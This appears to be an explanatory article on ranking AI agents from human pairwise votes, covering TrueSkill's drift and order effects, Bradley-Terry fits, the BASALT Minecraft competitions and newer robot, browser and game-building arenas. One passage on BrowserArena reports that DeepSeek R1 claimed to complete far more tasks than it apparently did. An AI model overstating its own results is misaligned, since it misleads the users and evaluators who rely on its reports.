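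A frozen agent's skill doesn't change, so its drift should be zero. TrueSkill's default drift makes old votes count for less than new ones, although they are equally informative, and it eventually stops σ from falling as votes accumulate. For two evenly matched agents, this happens when σ reaches about 0.8, because the drift then cancels the information from each new vote. At that point, a vote loses half its influence after roughly 60 more votes.

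*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of Minecraft agents, probably shows this floor. It collected 1,500 human comparisons of videos from six agents and a group of human players, and reported σ values between 0.8 and 1.0. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each of the seven appeared in about 430, enough to bring σ down to about 0.4 without drift. The paper does not list its drift setting, but the default would produce values close to those reported. If it used the default, another thousand comparisons would hardly have changed them.

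### Vote order and TrueSkill Through Time

Even with drift at zero, TrueSkill's scores depend on the order of the votes, because it approximates the Bayesian update. Exact updating would give the same scores for any order. In the table, two new agents win one vote each, and the one that won last ends up 3 points ahead, at 26.5 to 23.5, when exact updating would leave them tied.

Long runs make this much worse, as they do for Elo. If A and B from the running example start as new agents and all 20 of A's wins come first, updating without drift leaves A about 8 points behind B. If B's 10 wins come first, A finishes about 12 points ahead. Fitting Thurstone's model to all 30 votes at once puts A about 2.5 points ahead. When A's wins come first, they soon become predictable, so they lower σ only to about 4.4, and A's first defeat then moves each mean by more than 6 points. Shuffling the votes reduces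 the problem but doesn't remove it.

Updating once per vote has another drawback. Suppose C beats a newcomer, D, and D then beats every other agent. C's early win now looks much more impressive, but TrueSkill has already processed that vote and doesn't revisit it.

TrueSkill Through Time, which Dangauthier and colleagues introduced, solves both problems by going through the votes repeatedly. The software stores what each vote contributed to the beliefs about the two agents. When it returns to a vote, it removes the old contribution to avoid counting the vote twice. It then recalculates the contribution using what the other votes now imply about the two agents, and adds it back. The passes continue until the beliefs stop changing, at which point the order of the votes no longer affects them. With one win each, both agents end up back at 25.

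For players whose skill changes, the method also links each player's skill in one year to their skill in the years before and after. It passes information in both directions along this chain, so a result in 1992 can improve the estimate for 1975. Frozen agents don't need the chain, so organisers can put every vote in a single time step and use only the repeated passes.

Computing time is no obstacle, since Dangauthier and colleagues processed chess games involving 206,059 players in under ten minutes on an ordinary 2000s desktop processor. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025) provides the method for Julia, Python and R. By default, skill again drifts slightly between time steps, according to TrueSkillThroughTime's *Causal model* page, so anyone who gives frozen agents several dates should switch the drift off.

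### What σ leaves out

σ describes the uncertainty about each agent separately, so it is not the margin of error on an agent's place in the ranking. A ranking depends on differences between agents, and the uncertainty of a difference also depends on the *correlation* between the two estimates, which is how far they tend to be wrong in the same direction. TrueSkill discards this correlation after every vote.

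TrueSkill can understate the uncertainty in the difference between two agents' scores because it keeps a separate bell curve for each agent. For example, with two pairs of evenly matched agents, raters might cast 300 votes between A and B and 300 between C and D, but none across the pairs. With drift at zero, every σ falls to about 0.4. If the errors were independent, the difference between A and C would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. But the votes contain no information about whether A is better than C. The exact calculation gives a standard deviation of 8.3, because A and B could both be much better than C and D, or much worse. TrueSkill Through Time also keeps separate curves, so it has the same weakness.

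Ignoring correlations can also overstate the uncertainty. After the first vote between two new agents, their exact estimates have a correlation of 0.34. Ignoring it gives a standard deviation of 10.2 for the difference in skill, but the true figure is 8.3. The error is usually small when every agent has met every other equally often. Sparse or clustered schedules are more dangerous because they can make the difference between two agents look certain when it has barely been tested.

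TrueSkill also doesn't account for differences between raters. Cai and colleagues wrote criteria for every task and asked 15 students to judge 100 pairs each. The criteria should have reduced disagreement, but any preference a student still had could affect all 100 of their votes. TrueSkill lowers σ as if those votes came from 100 people drawn at random. Contradictory votes don't raise σ. In the table, the upset reduced σ more than the expected result did, so a low σ isn't evidence that raters agreed.

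Microsoft's leaderboards rank players by a cautious score, μ − 3σ, which starts at zero for a new player. This suits a games service, where players earn a high place by playing, but it is less suitable for comparing agents because it can put the agent that is probably better in a lower place. An agent with a mean of 30 and a σ of 3 scores 21, while one with a mean of 25 and a σ of 1 scores 22. Under TrueSkill's model, the first agent still has about a 94% chance of being better. It needs more votes, but a low rank would misrepresent the votes already collected.

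### Is TrueSkill better than Elo or Bradley-Terry?

Milani and colleagues give three reasons for choosing TrueSkill over Elo: it estimates uncertainty, it can handle more than two agents at once, and it adjusts faster to new agents. They compare TrueSkill with Elo and with scoring each agent separately, but not with a Bradley-Terry fit. Their three reasons are fair points against Elo but much weaker against Bradley-Terry.

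A Bradley-Terry fit also provides uncertainty estimates. Statisticians calculate standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, since a sharper peak means the votes determine the scores more precisely. In the running example, A's lead over B is 120 Elo points with a standard error of 56, and its lead over C is 241 with a standard error of 61. The calculation includes the correlations between scores that TrueSkill drops, so it gives the uncertainty of each difference directly. Like TrueSkill, it assumes independent votes. For an unbeaten agent, it also needs added prior information, such as Newman's imaginary opponent, whereas TrueSkill already includes a prior in its starting bell curve.

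Comparing several agents at once could save raters a lot of time. In an example from Microsoft Research, a single ranking of eight new players lowers σ from 8.3 to between 4.9 and 5.7, whereas one two-player result lowers it only to 7.19. Microsoft Research estimates that establishing a player's skill takes at least 3 eight-player games or 12 two-player games, though the real numbers can be up to three times higher.

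BASALT's raters watched only two videos at a time, so the competition didn't use this ability. It would also be hard to use for longer tasks. The human players in *BEDD* took six and a half minutes on average to build a village house, so four videos of that length would last 26 minutes, and the rater would have to remember the first while judging the last. Organisers who do collect rankings of several agents can use the Plackett-Luce model, a standard extension of Bradley-Terry. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best agent in the whole group and then the best of those that remain. If agents A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the chance that a rater ranks them in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%.

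TrueSkill adjusts much faster than Elo. Suppose a new agent starts at 1500 Elo points, should be at 1900, and plays only opponents at 1500. With K at 32, it gains at most 16 points per win, so it needs at least 25 wins to reach 1900. Herbrich and colleagues tracked two of the highest-rated players in a test version of the game Halo 2, and TrueSkill had estimated their skill after about 10 eight-player games, while their Elo scores were still climbing. Graepel and Herbrich (2006) acknowledge that Elo could reduce the problem by using larger steps for an agent's early games than for its later ones. Refitting a Bradley-Terry model after each batch of votes avoids the problem, because it gives a new agent the score that best fits all its results so far.

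In one-against-one Halo 2 games, TrueSkill picked the wrong winner 32.4% of the time, compared with 33.2% for Elo. The gap was wider when each system had to predict the games that the other considered most evenly matched. TrueSkill was wrong in 30.8% of these and Elo in 40.6%. This is good evidence that TrueSkill is better than Elo for matching human players online, where many are new. But the test didn't include a Bradley-Terry fit, and its players could improve between games, so it is weak evidence about which method is best for a fixed set of votes on frozen agents.

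Elo and TrueSkill ranked the Minecraft agents in *GROOT* in the same order. The six gaps between neighbouring agents ranged from 1.2 to 5.1 TrueSkill points, and with 1,500 votes any sensible method would probably have ordered most of these pairs the same way. The choice of method matters more when the agents' scores are closer or there are fewer votes.

For a published ranking of frozen agents, a Bradley-Terry fit with standard errors is the better default, because it doesn't depend on vote order and keeps the correlations between the agents' scores. TrueSkill, like Elo, is more useful while voting is still under way. But organisers should be careful about choosing pairs by TrueSkill's built-in measure of match quality, which is designed to find enjoyable games. This measure gives two new agents 0.45 and two settled, equally good agents nearly 1, although a vote on the new pair would be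 far more informative. BASALT's criterion, the expected reduction in uncertainty, suits a ranking better.

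## What happened when Minecraft agents were ranked by human judges?

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 are the most fully documented case of people ranking agents by watching them act. Teams entered agents for four Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen in a village and building a village house. The agents are now outdated, but the records are still useful because the organisers published the scores, the formula that combined them and, for 2022, the votes.

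### 2021: thousands of votes from a few raters

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. The organisers added a baseline agent trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to copy recorded human play. For each vote, a hired contractor compared videos of two agents doing the same task on the same seed. Shah and colleagues expected an agent's skill to vary a lot between tasks, so they computed separate TrueSkill scores for each task. They collected thousands of votes, stopping when the order looked reasonably stable. By then an agent's σ was typically about 0.7.

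| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

The three prizewinners did well on different tasks. KAIROS came first because of its waterfalls, although obsidian beat it on the other three tasks.

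### The formula that decided first place

To name one winner, the organisers had to combine four sets of scores. With a plain average, a task on which the agents were far apart would dominate the result. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of the agents' scores on a task and divide by their standard deviation, so that every task has the same spread. (This standard deviation measures how far apart the agents are. It isn't TrueSkill's σ.)

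The remedy fails when all the agents do about equally badly. Their standard deviation is then close to zero, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones. Shah and colleagues therefore used

(x − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1),

so that the denominator could never fall below 1.

Hardly anyone made progress on the house task, and all eleven scores lay within 0.30 points of each other. On TrueSkill's default scale, a 0.30-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. The standard deviation was 0.09, so dividing the scores by it would have made these small differences about eleven times larger.

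The limit affected more than the house task. Full normalisation would give each task a standard deviation of 1, but the published scores have standard deviations of about 0.5 for the cave and 0.7 for the animal pen. The organisers must therefore have divided by 1 on at least three of the four tasks. Without the limit, obsidian would have averaged about 1.3, NotYourRL 0.9, mina 0.7 and KAIROS 0.5, so KAIROS, the winner, would have come fourth.

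Some limit was clearly right, because a tiny lead in failed house-building shouldn't count as much as a large lead in waterfalls. But the value of 1 was a judgment call, and a limit of 0.8 would have put obsidian first. Organisers who combine tasks this way should fix the formula before they see any votes and report whether the winner changes under reasonable alternatives.

### Would a rerun have given the same order?

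Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the evaluation could plausibly have reordered the top three. Their figures support this. If each task score has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the errors are independent, an average over four tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 0.5. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06, so on those assumptions obsidian had about a 45% chance of being the better entry.

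The organisers were more confident that the top three were ahead of everyone else, but NotYourRL's lead over mina is less certain than it looks in the table. The lead was 0.50, or one standard deviation, which leaves about a 16% chance that mina was better.

The σ of 0.7 may be too large, though. If eleven equally good agents each had a random error of 0.7, their scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.7, but in the house task it was 0.09. The scores were probably this close because raters called a tie in 80% of the 2021 votes, and a tie pulls two agents' scores together.

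A stable ranking is also limited evidence, because it might not hold with other raters or new episodes. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for casting the votes, and more votes from the same eight on the same recordings would make the ranking more stable without testing either possibility. The organisers did retrain the leading agents from the teams' code and check that the new copies behaved like the originals, so the result was at least not peculiar to one training run.

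The competition's public leaderboard, which teams could follow while improving their agents, was much less reliable because it had too few votes. The final order was completely different. Shah and colleagues recommended making such a leaderboard accurate or dropping it.

For 2022, the organisers chose a substitute that took less work, according to the rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* page. An organiser would watch a single recording and grade it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant as good as a random agent, 2 as good as the baseline and 5 as good as a human. These grades had no influence on the final result, which was wise because one lucky or unlucky episode could change a grade.

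### 2022: paid raters and a Minecraft quiz

For the second competition, the organisers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Raters needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate of 99%. They also had to score at least 65% on a Minecraft quiz, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player.

Milani and colleagues report that the organisers then read the written justifications and removed 417 answers, 12% of the total, for duplicated or irrelevant text, leaving 3,049 valid votes from 65 raters. They found that the justifications helped substantially in catching poor work, and they recommend them to other competitions. Ties fell to between 28% and 44% of votes, depending on the task, but the switch to new raters may explain some of the drop.

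The votes were unevenly spread across the raters. Around ten people cast more than 100 votes each, and the most active cast about 300, a tenth of the total. Together, those ten people therefore cast at least 40% of the votes. Milani and colleagues call the pool healthily diverse, and it was broader than in 2021. Still, if the ten busiest raters happened to share a preference, it could decide the order of closely ranked agents.

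Each vote took 5.1 minutes on average. House votes took 6.3 minutes, but a single house episode could last twelve minutes, so raters probably didn't watch many of these videos in full at normal speed. The judging cost $14,849, or $4.87 per valid vote.

Each pair of agents received few votes. The number of votes per task ranged from 682 for the waterfall to 914 for the animal pen, so an even spread over the 136 pairs would give each pair between 5 and 7 votes. The actual counts varied because software chose the pairs. The average was 6.6 votes per pair for six agents that Milani and colleagues examined closely in *BEDD*, including the winner, both humans and the random agent.

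The organisers used ten seeds for each task. With one recording per seed, an agent's score on a task depended on just ten episodes, and the 17 agents produced 680 recordings across the four tasks. Each recording appeared in about nine votes on average.

### The 2022 result

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
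| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

GoUp won clearly, with an average score of 0.73. (Milani and colleagues give its total as 2.09 in their text, but the four scores in their table add up to 2.91, which matches that average.) GoUp's agent combined trained detectors for caves, animals and flat ground with hand-written scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors.

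No agent came close to the two human players, who were experts from the group that ran the benchmark. The humans' lowest score on any task was 1.94, while the best score by a submitted agent was 1.21. The random agent came last on every task. Both results are a useful check on the votes, because a ranking that put random key presses in the middle would have discredited them.

The middle of the ranking is much less trustworthy. Eight of the eleven teams listed had averages between −0.15 and −0.38, and UniTeam and voggite, which won second and third prize, were only 0.07 apart. Milani and colleagues plot each agent's σ, but the formula for the final ranking uses only the means, so the leaderboard doesn't show how certain each team's place is. The organisers could have shown this by drawing random scores from each agent's bell curves, recomputing the averages thousands of times and reporting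 how often each team finished second.

Another problem is that the reference agents distorted the teams' scores. The 2022 scores are consistent only if the organisers included the humans and the random agent when they calculated each task's mean and standard deviation. The humans' large lead increased the standard deviation, which shrank the gaps between the teams' scores. The further ahead the humans were on a task, the less that task counted in deciding between two teams. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from the submitted agents alone, then placing the humans on the same scale, would avoid this.

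For the same reason, GoUp's 0.73 can't be compared with KAIROS's 0.67 from the year before, when the table included no humans. Readers also can't predict votes from a normalised score unless the organisers publish the number they divided by.

The votes measured how well an agent behaved, whatever method produced it. The competition's advisers awarded separate research prizes, favouring elegant and ambitious approaches even when the scores were low. Two of the three teams they chose, KAIROS and KABasalt, had finished below the baseline. KAIROS had won in 2021 with an agent that relied heavily on hand-written code, and entered a new learning algorithm in 2022.

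### The votes as a permanent leaderboard

After the competition, Milani and colleagues released the votes and recordings as part of *BEDD*, along with almost 14,000 videos of people completing the tasks, for training agents. The dataset also includes the raters' answers to more specific questions. Together with the overall verdicts, these answers make up 27,905 judgments, or about nine per vote.

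These extra answers help to explain an agent's rank and show its developers where to look for problems, which a single score would not. On the waterfall task, GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as humans, but it was much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. In the cave task, it searched sensible areas but still struggled to find caves, so Milani and colleagues suspect a problem with its cave detector.

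Raters' judgments of whether an agent had harmed the village need careful interpretation. The random agent did well on this question, presumably because it achieved very little. Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to test future data, since it should do badly on every question except the one about harm.

Researchers can also use the release as a fixed leaderboard by adding votes on a new agent to the old ones. In 2022 each agent appeared in about 360 votes on average. At the same price per vote, collecting 360 votes on a new agent would cost about $1,750, roughly an eighth of the original cost. Milani and colleagues presented the dataset again at a machine-learning workshop in 2024.

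Adding agents this way carries two risks. First, all the votes on a new agent come from new raters, while the votes between old agents come from the 65 raters of 2022. If the new raters care less about speed, for example, or are more forgiving of ugly buildings, the new agent's score will partly reflect those preferences. Having the new raters repeat some of the old comparisons would reveal a large difference in taste. Second, the evaluation seeds are public, so a developer could tune an agent to those worlds. A few votes on fresh seeds would guard against this, but someone would have to rerun the old agents on them.

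### Changing the question

BASALT's main ranking is based on one question, which agent did the task better. The KAIROS team later asked raters other questions about the same videos. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) compares the team's winning agent with two other agents and with human players. The winning agent, called the hybrid, learned to navigate from human play and used hand-written code for most other subtasks. The engineered agent was almost identical but navigated using randomly chosen commands. The third agent used only behavioural cloning.

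Seven raters filled in 268 forms. Each form showed two videos and asked which agent had done the task best, which had been fastest and which had behaved more like a human. Goecks and colleagues computed a separate TrueSkill score for each question. These are their results for the waterfall:

| Question | Behavioural cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the task | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
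| Fastest | 14.7 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 18.9 |
| Most human-like | 21.3 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 26.5 |

The human players came second for quality and third for speed. Goecks and colleagues explain that people spent longer looking for a good place to put the waterfall. The gap in speed is large, about four standard deviations if we combine the two σ values, but the hybrid's lead over the humans for quality is only about one, which is weak evidence that the agent made better waterfalls.

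On the cave and animal-pen tasks, the order also depended on the question judges were asked, but on the house task it did not. When Goecks and colleagues combined all four tasks, every question gave the same order: human, hybrid, engineered, behavioural cloning. An overall ranking can therefore look independent of the question even when the rankings for single tasks depend on it.

The human videos were a random selection from the competition's training data, and the players hadn't always completed the task, so these results don't show that an agent had matched people at waterfalls in 2021. In 2022, the expert players beat every submitted agent at waterfalls by a wide margin. "Human level" on such a leaderboard means the level of the particular people whose recordings the organisers used. The KAIROS team also drew videos at random instead of matching them by seed, so some votes will have compared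 an easy hillside with a hard one.

Goecks and colleagues give some score differences as percentages. For instance, they report that the hybrid scored 53% higher than the humans for speed. These percentages are meaningless because the zero point of a TrueSkill score is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would reduce the 53% to 8%.

### One rating for thirty tasks

*GROOT*, a 2023 study, used both Elo and TrueSkill to rate six agents and a group of human players on 30 short tasks, such as collecting wood, enchanting a sword and building a snow golem. Cai and colleagues combined the votes from all the tasks into a single rating for each player, so they had no task scores to normalise.

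Raters followed a written scale for every task. For the snow golem, a finished golem was best, followed by placing both kinds of block, then one kind, then none. This scale works only because the steps are easy to list. A similar scale for a beautiful waterfall would leave out most of what made raters prefer one waterfall to another.

Cai and colleagues seem to have fed each vote to TrueSkill only once. They describe 1,500 rating updates, and they report in their appendix that 15 students judged 100 pairs each, which makes 1,500 votes, although they mention ten raters elsewhere. Reusing votes would have made σ too small. The votes also depended less on individual recordings than BASALT's did, because each agent supplied ten recordings per task. The six agents alone had 1,800 recordings, more than the number of votes.

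Elo and TrueSkill ranked the agents in the same order and gave similar predictions for the top two. The study's own agent, also called GROOT, led the best rival by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to a predicted 70% of the votes between them. Its lead of 3.3 TrueSkill points corresponds to 71%.

There were about 71 votes for each of the 21 pairs of players, but fewer than three per pair on any one task, so the rating is an average across tasks and depends on which ones the researchers included. GROOT was well ahead overall but lost to its closest rival, STEVE-1, on the crafting tasks. A benchmark with more crafting would have narrowed the gap.

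OpenAI had trained the last-placed agent to obtain diamonds. Wherever Cai and colleagues put it, it began by looking for trees, the first step towards a diamond. It ranked below an earlier version without that training, though it would probably have ranked above that version on a benchmark about obtaining diamonds.

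## How are robots, computer-use agents and AI-built games ranked today?

Since the Minecraft competitions, researchers have used human votes to rank newer kinds of agent. For robot arms, Jangir and colleagues showed people pairs of videos from a simulator, while in *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) researchers ran real arms and judged the results on the spot. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) ranks web-browsing agents using votes from people who set the tasks themselves. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding agents by having people play two video games that different agents wrote from the same description.

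| Study | Agents | Votes | Votes per pair | What a rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jangir and colleagues | 6 robot-control programs | 8,749 | 583 | Two videos of simulated arms |
| Atreya and colleagues | 7 robot-control programs | 612 | 29 | Two live attempts by a real arm |
| Anupam and colleagues | 5 language models, each controlling a browser | 109 | 11 | Two answers, with the steps behind them |
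| Bai and colleagues | 4 coding agents | Not reported | Not reported | Two games to play |

The figures for votes per pair are averages.

### Giving two robots the same start

In both robot studies, the agent is a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Robotics researchers call this a policy. A shared seed gives both agents the same start in Minecraft, but no seed can do this for a real table with a carrot and a plate on it.

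Jangir and colleagues copy real scenes into a simulator so that every agent can start from exactly the same scene. Their software starts from a video of a real robot at work. It finds the camera's position by adjusting a computer model of the arm until the model lines up with the arm in the video. It then cuts out the objects, turns each into a 3D model, and uses Google's Gemini model to estimate the object's mass and friction. Finally, it fills in the background and tunes the simulated motors until the simulated arm follows the real arm's recorded path.

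The raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had first judged at least 8 of 10 easy pairs correctly. For each pair of videos, they described what each robot had done and then chose a winner or a tie. π0 and X-VLA ranked above the other four agents. The ranking's confidence intervals allow for errors in the Bradley-Terry model but assume that votes are independent.

The main doubt is whether a ranking from simulation holds for real robots. Jangir and colleagues tested this with three agents on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two agents succeeded both in simulation and on a real robot, and the third failed in both, which is encouraging but very little evidence. The votes also cover only scenes from Bridge, a collection of robot videos that developers often use for training. An AI model scored the agents on scenes from another collection, giving X-VLA 0% and RoboVLM, which had ranked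 below it in the votes, 19%.

Atreya and colleagues used real robots and let the scene change from vote to vote. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm and could choose any task and arrangement of objects. For each vote, a central server picked two of the seven agents at random and sent the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator set up the scene, wrote an instruction and ran one agent, then restored the scene as closely as possible and ran the other. The evaluator then scored each run's progress from 0 to 100, picked the better agent and explained the choice in writing. The scene has to match only within a vote, which is much easier than matching it across seven laboratories.

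Each of the 612 votes compared two new episodes, which makes them stronger evidence than the same number of votes on reused recordings. In the simulated study, 15 pairs of agents were compared in 70 environments, so each pair received about eight votes per environment. If the researchers recorded each agent only once per environment, all eight votes were about the same two videos. One mistake by an agent could then have affected about 40 votes, because each agent was compared with five others.

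### Allowing for easy and hard tasks

When evaluators choose their own tasks, some will be too hard for both agents and some too easy, and others will suit a specialist. A plain Bradley-Terry fit treats these differences as noise. Atreya and colleagues instead assume that tasks fall into a few groups, or buckets, and that the chance of A winning a vote is

P(A beats B) = Σ<sub>t</sub> ν<sub>t</sub> · q<sub>A,t</sub> · (1 − q<sub>B,t</sub>), where q<sub>A,t</sub> = 1/(1+e^-(s<sub>A</sub> + ψ<sub>A,t</sub> − τ<sub>t</sub>)).

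Here ν<sub>t</sub> is the share of votes from bucket t, and q<sub>A,t</sub> is the chance that agent A solves a task in that bucket. This chance rises with the agent's score s<sub>A</sub> and falls with the bucket's difficulty τ<sub>t</sub>. The adjustment ψ<sub>A,t</sub> accounts for A being unusually good or bad at that kind of task. Under this formula, A wins a vote when A solves the task and B fails.

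Suppose A solves 60% of medium tasks and B solves 40%. A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%, so A is favoured 2.25 to 1 when exactly one of them succeeds. On much harder tasks, A might solve 7.0% and B 3.2%. A alone then succeeds in 6.8% of comparisons and B alone in 3.0%, but the odds are still 2.25 to 1. Difficulty therefore changes how often exactly one agent succeeds, but only the adjustments can change which agent is favoured, for instance when one is better with drawers and the other with cloth.

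The formula doesn't fit the way evaluators voted. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave both episodes the same progress mark but still clearly preferred one, for example because the arm moved faster or more confidently. The model can't represent a preference between two failures or two successes. Evaluators always have to pick a winner, but the model's probabilities of a win for A and a win for B add up to only 52% on the medium tasks and 10% on the hard ones. An extended version with ties leaves a smaller gap.

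The researchers choose the number of buckets, then fit the model with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. Starting from a guess, the algorithm calculates how likely each vote is to belong to each bucket, uses those probabilities to adjust the scores and difficulties, and repeats.

This procedure uses only the names of the two agents and the result, not the task descriptions, so it treats every win for A over B alike, whether the task involved a drawer or a towel. Without ties, the data therefore amount to 21 win rates, one for each pair of agents. Even with just two buckets, the model has to estimate 24 numbers: seven scores, fourteen adjustments, two difficulties and one share. The votes can't determine all of these, so the estimates also depend on penalties on large scores and adjustments. Sorting the votes by their recorded instructions would give the model much more information.

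Even so, the model did well in the study's main test. After each vote, evaluators also ran the other five agents on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 episodes. Atreya and colleagues created a reference ranking from the agents' average progress marks over all episodes. The task-aware model matched this ranking better than Elo or Bradley-Terry. All three matched it better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per agent. About 100 votes were enough for a good match.

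The comparison with the conventional test gives the votes an advantage. The reference ranking covers the same tasks as the votes, whereas the conventional test used different ones, and evaluators voted on two-sevenths of the episodes in the reference ranking. The result is good evidence that a few hundred votes can replace thousands of episodes on the same tasks, but weaker evidence that they would predict performance on new tasks.

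### Letting users set the tasks

Web agents face a similar variety of tasks. In Anupam and colleagues' study, each rater typed in a task that required a browser. The examples they were given included comparing bus fares from Boston to New York and listing the top chess players from Belgium. The website then drew two of five language models at random, with equal probability. Both models used the same browser-control software, so any difference between the episodes should come from the models or from luck. When both had finished, the rater saw each model's answer, a list of its steps and an animation of the pages it visited.

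The two agents had the same task but slightly different conditions. Each worked in its own browser on the live web, where one may meet a captcha (a test meant to block automated visitors) that the other doesn't. Neither a fixed random seed nor a careful evaluator can prevent this. More votes on more tasks would average out these differences, unless websites flag one agent's behaviour as suspicious more often than the other's.

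More votes would be expensive. The researchers approved 213 responses but kept 109, from 98 people, because of outages, logging problems and invalid answers. They paid the participants about $1,000, or $9 per usable vote, nearly twice what BASALT paid in 2022. The payments also covered a new task and comments on individual steps, which the researchers used to find common faults.

DeepSeek R1 came first, although it was the only one of the five models that couldn't process screenshots. With about 11 votes per pair, luck could easily explain this. R1 may also have won votes by sounding successful. In a separate test on the BBC's website, it never detected a pop-up banner, yet it reported completing 54% of the tasks, compared with 24% for o4-mini, the next highest. Raters could check such reports against the steps and the animation, but they may not have done so thoroughly. When Anupam and colleagues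 later showed some of the same episodes to new raters, they took an average of 57 seconds to choose.

*CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing agents that operate a computer, also asks people to pick the better of two episodes. To account for small numbers of votes, its leaderboard design withholds an agent's rating until the agent has taken part in 30 comparisons, and shows a range of ranks instead of a single place. In a schematic example with anonymous agents, the highest-rated one has 86 judgments, a rating of 1140 with a 95% interval from 1073 to 1206, and a rank of "1 to 2". Such a display would have been useful for BrowserArena, where each of the five models appeared in about 44 votes on average.

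### Playing games that agents have built

Bai and colleagues gave coding agents 108 specifications for browser games, each 2,500 to 5,100 words long and some with reference images. The agents started from an empty folder and typically worked for several hours on each game. Each agent was a language model together with the coding program that runs it, such as OpenAI's Codex. Because each model ran in only one program, the ranking can't separate the model's effect from the program's.

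In the public arena, a participant plays two games from the same specification, in random order, and votes for the better one. The researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model with one score per agent, counting a tie or a vote for "both bad" as half a win for each side. They publish each result as an *expected win rate*, which is the average of the model's predicted chances against each of the other agents:

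expected win rate of a = (1/(K − 1)) Σ<sub>b≠a</sub> 1/(1+e^-(s<sub>a</sub> − s<sub>b</sub>)),

where K is the number of agents.

| Agent | Functional score | Expected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.4 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 64.7 | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| GLM-5.3 in Zcode | 51.2 | 35.8% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi CLI | 59.8 | 25.9% | 27.4% |

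The functional score comes from automated tests of whether a game's code follows the specified rules, such as how much damage an attack does. The tests don't check what appears on screen. Astra and Kimi K3 nearly tied on them, but Astra's expected win rate was more than twice Kimi K3's. A game can follow its rules and still be ugly or awkward to control, so votes can add information that automated tests miss.

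Bai and colleagues link the difference to how the agents looked for bugs. Kimi K3 spent 64% of its debugging on checks that don't display the game, while the two Codex agents spent about 90% on building the full game and testing it, partly in a live browser. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on four agents, and the two that tested this way used the same coding program, which could also explain the difference.

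An expected win rate is easier to read than a score, and it accounts for the strength of the opponents an agent met. In the running example, A, B and C have expected win rates of 73%, 50% and 27%, the same as their raw win rates, because every pair met equally often. Adding the weak agent D, which met only C, lifted C's raw win rate above B's, but the expected win rates, now 66% for B and 49% for C, keep the two in the right order.

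However, B's figure also rose from 50% to 66%, even though B itself didn't change, because the average now includes a very weak opponent. Expected win rates therefore can't be compared between arenas, or within one arena before and after a new agent joins. Astra leads Kimi K3 by about 260 Elo points, so it should win about 82% of votes between the two, but this doesn't mean that its games are twice as good.

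Bai and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't publish the number of votes or uncertainty intervals for the human preference scores. Their appendix on the voting says a completed study must report vote counts, how repeat votes were treated, and uncertainty that accounts for who cast the votes. Until they report these, readers can't tell whether GLM-5.3 beats Kimi K3. The gap between the Codex agents and the other two is much larger, so it is more likely to last.

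### Weighting votes by the chance of the pairing

The raw win rates in the games study show that some agents appeared more often than others. Each vote counts as one win for one agent or half a win for each, so the average win rate over all appearances must be 50%. The simple average of the four published rates is 46.8%, so the two Codex agents must have made up between 55% and 64% of all appearances.

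To correct for uneven pairing, the researchers weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the arena's software would draw that type of pairing. Suppose the software picks A-B 60% of the time and A-C and B-C 20% each. Out of 90 votes, about 54 will be on A-B and 18 on each of the other pairs. With the weights scaled to average one, each A-B vote counts as 0.56 and every other vote as 1.67. Each pair then has a total weight of about 30, as if all three pairs had been drawn equally often. The fit multiplies each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by its weight.

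Inverse weighting gives every pair of agents equal influence, even when some pairs have more votes than others. This helps when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, because uneven pairing can then put agents in the wrong order. If the model were exactly right, the weights would be unnecessary, because any connected set of pairs would lead to the same scores given enough votes.

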